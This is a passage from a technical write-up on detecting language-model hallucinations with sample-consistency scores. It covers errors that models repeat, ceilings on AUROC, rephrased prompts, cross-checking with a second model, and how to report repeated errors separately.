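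How often even a single model repeats its errors also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) separates errors that persist when the prompt changes from those that look random. Most errors on TruthfulQA persisted, as expected from a set of questions about popular myths. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, were random much more often.

### A ceiling on AUROC

Repeated errors limit how well any agreement score can rank claims. Suppose that every true claim scores 1, that a share $q$ of the false claims also scores 1, and that the other false claims score less. A random true claim beats a random false claim with probability $1-q$ and ties with it with probability $q$. A tie counts half, so

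$$\text{AUROC} = (1-q) + \frac{q}{2} = 1 - \frac{q}{2}$$

If $q$ is 0.4, AUROC cannot exceed 0.80, however many samples are drawn. The ceiling is lower if some true claims score below 1, because those claims rank below the repeated errors instead of tying with them. If only half of the true claims score 1, the ceiling for $q = 0.4$ falls to 0.70.

A measured AUROC doesn't reveal $q$. An AUROC of 0.80 implies that $q$ is at most 0.4, but it is compatible with any value from 0 to 0.4. Here are three invented tests that all give 0.80:

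- All true claims score 1, and so do 40% of the false ones.
- No false claim scores above 0.5. All of them score exactly 0.5, while 80% of true claims score 1 and the other 20% score 0.2.
- The score ranks every claim perfectly, half of the claims are true, and the grader mislabels a random 20% of them.

A researcher would need evidence from outside the model to detect errors it repeats, a better way to score truths it rarely states, and better labels if the existing ones are wrong.

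None of these studies measured $q$ for claims in long answers, but Bouchard and colleagues' filtering result gives a rough upper limit. When they deleted the lower-scoring half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims, about 5 of every 28 false claims survived. A false claim that nearly every sample repeats should be in the higher-scoring half, so repeated errors were probably no more than about 18% of the errors. With $q = 0.18$ the ceiling would be 0.91, well above the measured 0.79. True claims with low scores therefore probably explain much of the gap, and the filter did delete 27 of every 72 true claims. The estimate relies on the grader's labels and on an entailment classifier that may score some repeated claims too low.

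### Truths that few samples mention

A model can leave out a fact it has learned, because a short biography has room for only some of what it could include. Such an omission lowers a claim's entailment score but counts as agreement in its non-contradiction score. If most omissions were only a matter of selection, penalizing them should make entailment scores worse at predicting errors.

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, checking whether other samples entailed a claim predicted errors better than checking only that they didn't contradict it. Entailment had a higher AUROC than non-contradiction in all ten combinations of model and prompt set, by 0.06 to 0.09 on biographies and 0.03 to 0.08 on science and geography. This suggests that samples omit false claims more often than true ones, so an omission is some evidence of error.

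However, the two scores differ in more than how they treat omissions, because they use different outputs of the classifier. Contrasted entailment is a closer comparison, since it is meant to leave out neutral verdicts. Entailment beat it by at most 0.04, and the two were level on Llama-4's biographies. Even this comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of omissions, because silent samples still add noise to contrasted entailment. Bouchard and colleagues also used only one classifier, and their Wikipedia-based labels may count obscure true claims as false, which would favour entailment.

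Nor does the result show that an omission says anything about a particular claim. It may only show that the claim is minor, and that minor claims are more often wrong. Take 100 invented claims:

| Kind of claim | True | False | Samples that omit each claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prominent | 54 | 6 | 20% |
| Minor | 18 | 22 | 80% |

On average, 35% of samples omit a true claim and 67% omit a false one. A score based on these omission rates would have an AUROC of 0.77, the same as entailment's average on biographies. But the score would be useless among minor claims alone, where samples omit true and false claims equally often. An editor could do as well as the score by checking minor claims first, without generating any samples.

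Researchers could test for this by grouping claims by type, such as dates of birth, employers and awards, and computing AUROC within each group. If entailment still beat non-contradiction there, prominence would be a less likely explanation.

A user could respond more directly by asking the model about the claims that the samples omit. Three samples omit Marrane's flora, so the user could ask the model several times which books she published. If it names the flora each time, the samples probably left it out because they selected other facts to include. Asking only about claims that several samples omit would take fewer calls than asking about all 25 claims in an answer, though any advantage over plain entailment is untested here.

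### Rephrasing the question

Sampling more answers to the same prompt will not expose an error that the model repeats, so Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SAC3*, change the prompt. When they asked GPT-3.5 whether 3691 is a prime number, it repeatedly answered no and gave false factors. When they asked whether 3691 can only be divided by 1 and itself, it correctly answered yes.

The method has a language model write ten rephrasings of a question and discards any that change its meaning. The model being tested answers each rephrasing once, and a language model judges whether each new question-and-answer pair means the same as the original. A second model also answers the questions. The table shows AUROCs on two sets of open questions, with GPT-3.5 as the model being tested and Guanaco-33B as the second model.

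| What the original answer is compared with | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten more answers to the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Answers to ten rephrasings | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| The second model's answers | 0.880 | 0.727 |
| Both models' answers | 0.870 | 0.772 |

Rephrasing raised AUROC by about 0.07 on both sets. It needs the same number of answers as ordinary sampling, plus extra calls to write and check the rephrasings. After about five rephrasings, adding more helped less.

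The more striking results come from questions about prime numbers and US senators, where rephrasing raised AUROC from 0.66 for the primes and 0.56 for the senators to above 0.99 for both. But Zhang, Li and colleagues wrote the wrong answers for these tests, and the correct answer was always yes for the primes and no for the senators. A model that said yes to every rephrased question about primes would get a perfect score without knowing any arithmetic. The results on open questions are a better guide to how much rephrasing is likely to help.

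Rephrasing the prompt can reveal an error only if the error depends on the wording. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, most of the TruthfulQA errors persisted when the prompt changed, so rephrasing would miss many of them.

For a long answer, replacing "Write a biography of Elsbeth Marrane" with "Describe the life of Elsbeth Marrane" may change very little. Asking which institutions she directed changes the prompt more, but the user then has to compare the new answers with the original claim as well as with one another.

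### Asking a second model

Comparing a model's answers with a second model's can expose an error that the first repeats however the question is worded. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made repeated errors.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, tested how much a second model's answers help detect errors on short factual questions. They first trained a neural network to detect errors as well as possible from the agreement among a model's own answers. Existing scores did nearly as well, so better formulas for combining those agreement values would probably add little. Adding a second model's answers clearly improved detection, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

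With Llama-3-70B as the second model, the largest average gain in AUROC was 0.10 on two question sets and 0.07 on the third. Checking every answer of a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation.

To call the second model less often, Xue and colleagues accept answers with high agreement, reject those with low agreement, and use the second model only for the rest. Calling it for about 40% to 49% of questions kept 70% of the gain. Keeping 95% of the gain required calling it for 72% to 86.5% of questions, which saves fairly few calls.

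This design accepts repeated errors without sending them to the second model, because the sampled answers agree on them completely. This may partly explain why the last part of the gain takes so many calls, although Xue and colleagues don't report repeated errors separately.

In *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) look for the cases that this design would miss. They measure how similar a model's answers are to one another, subtract how similar they are to other models' answers, and add the difference to the usual uncertainty score. Across five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and ten long-form tasks, disagreement between models was higher on incorrect answers precisely when the model's own samples agreed. The combined score also ranked answers better than the model's own agreement did.

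These results are the most relevant to long text, but the method compares whole answers. It can suggest that a biography contains a confident error without showing that the error is the claim about the Antwerp garden. To find the false claim, a user would have to compare each claim with the second model's answers, which may omit true details as the first model's do.

Tan and colleagues have the second model read the first model's answer and train a classifier on the second model's internal states, which avoids generating further answers. Combining this classifier with the one trained on the first model's states raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.81 to 0.86. In one test on Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors, a classifier that used only Llama-3.1-70B's states scored 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one that used only Qwen's own. A classifier that uses only the second model's states needs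 only text from the first model, but it also needs labelled training data and a second model with open weights.

When the second model is much larger, part of the gain may come from that model's greater knowledge. A user who can run it on every answer should consider asking it the original question instead.

#### When both models are wrong

Suppose a second model supports every true claim and contradicts every false one, except that it also supports a share $r$ of the errors the first model repeats. The ceiling on AUROC then rises from $1-q/2$ to $1-qr/2$. With $q = 0.4$, the ceiling is 0.98 if $r$ is 0.1 and 0.90 if $r$ is 0.5. In practice, a second model also fails to support some true claims, which lowers AUROC further.

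Estimates of how often models share errors vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

This 87% is consistent with Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. The Colombian figure covers only models that were already wrong and were choosing from a short list of options. Tan and colleagues' figure also includes questions that the second model answered correctly, and it counts a shared error only if the second model made it every time. It could therefore be too low for a user who asks the second model only once.

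How often two models give the same wrong answer also depends on which models are paired. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) examined pairs of answers to graduate-level science questions in which at least one model was wrong. Across four pairs of models, both gave the same wrong answer in 2% to 47% of these cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more agreement on wrong answers between models with the same developer or architecture, so a second model from another company is a better check. It also found more of this agreement between accurate models, which suggests that cross-checking could become less effective as models improve.

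### Where to spend outside checks

If two models learned the same falsehood, comparing their answers won't reveal it. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) concludes that comparing claims with external evidence is the most direct way to detect errors that come from wrong knowledge. Searching for evidence on every claim is slow and expensive, so a natural plan is to check only the claims with low consistency scores.

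Based on Bouchard and colleagues' filtering result, checking the lower-scoring half of the biography claims would find about 23 of every 28 errors, at about two checks per error. Finding the other 5 would take about ten checks each. These figures assume that every check gives the right verdict.

An editor who can check only a fixed number of claims should therefore check mostly low-scoring ones. Checking no high-scoring claims is risky if readers can see the scores, because they are most likely to trust an error with a perfect score. The editor could reserve some checks for high-scoring claims that would do the most harm if false, and for those that a second model contradicts. The editor could also check a small random sample of the rest to estimate how many errors both models share.

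### Reporting repeated errors separately

A single AUROC combines repeated and varying errors, but a test can easily separate them. AUROC is an average over false claims, so

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{varying}} + q\,A_{\text{repeated}}$$

where each AUROC on the right compares one group of false claims with the same set of true claims. Suppose that these two AUROCs are 0.88 and 0.46, which were Tan and colleagues' averages for semantic entropy. If a model makes 80 varying errors and 20 repeated ones, the overall AUROC is 0.80. If a larger model makes only 30 varying errors but the same 20 repeated ones, $q$ doubles to 0.4 and AUROC falls to 0.71. The detector is as good as before on each kind of error, and the larger model makes half as many errors in total.

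For long answers, a researcher could define a repeated error as a false claim that at least nine of ten samples support, and choose that rule before seeing the results. The report should give the temperature and the number of samples, because both affect the number of repeated errors found. A false claim that the model makes 80% of the time would meet this rule in about 38% of ten-sample sets, so a separate set of samples is useful for checking that the errors recur.

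Labels need the most careful checking when a claim is marked false but has a high agreement score. Suppose a test has 300 false claims, of which 30 are repeated errors. If the grader also rejects 70 true claims because Wikipedia omits them, and 42 of those have high scores, the test will appear to contain 72 repeated errors, more than half of which are actually true claims. Since this group is small, people can check every claim in it against sources beyond Wikipedia. They can then report how many repeated errors remain, what share of all errors these make up, and how many a second model or a search would have caught.
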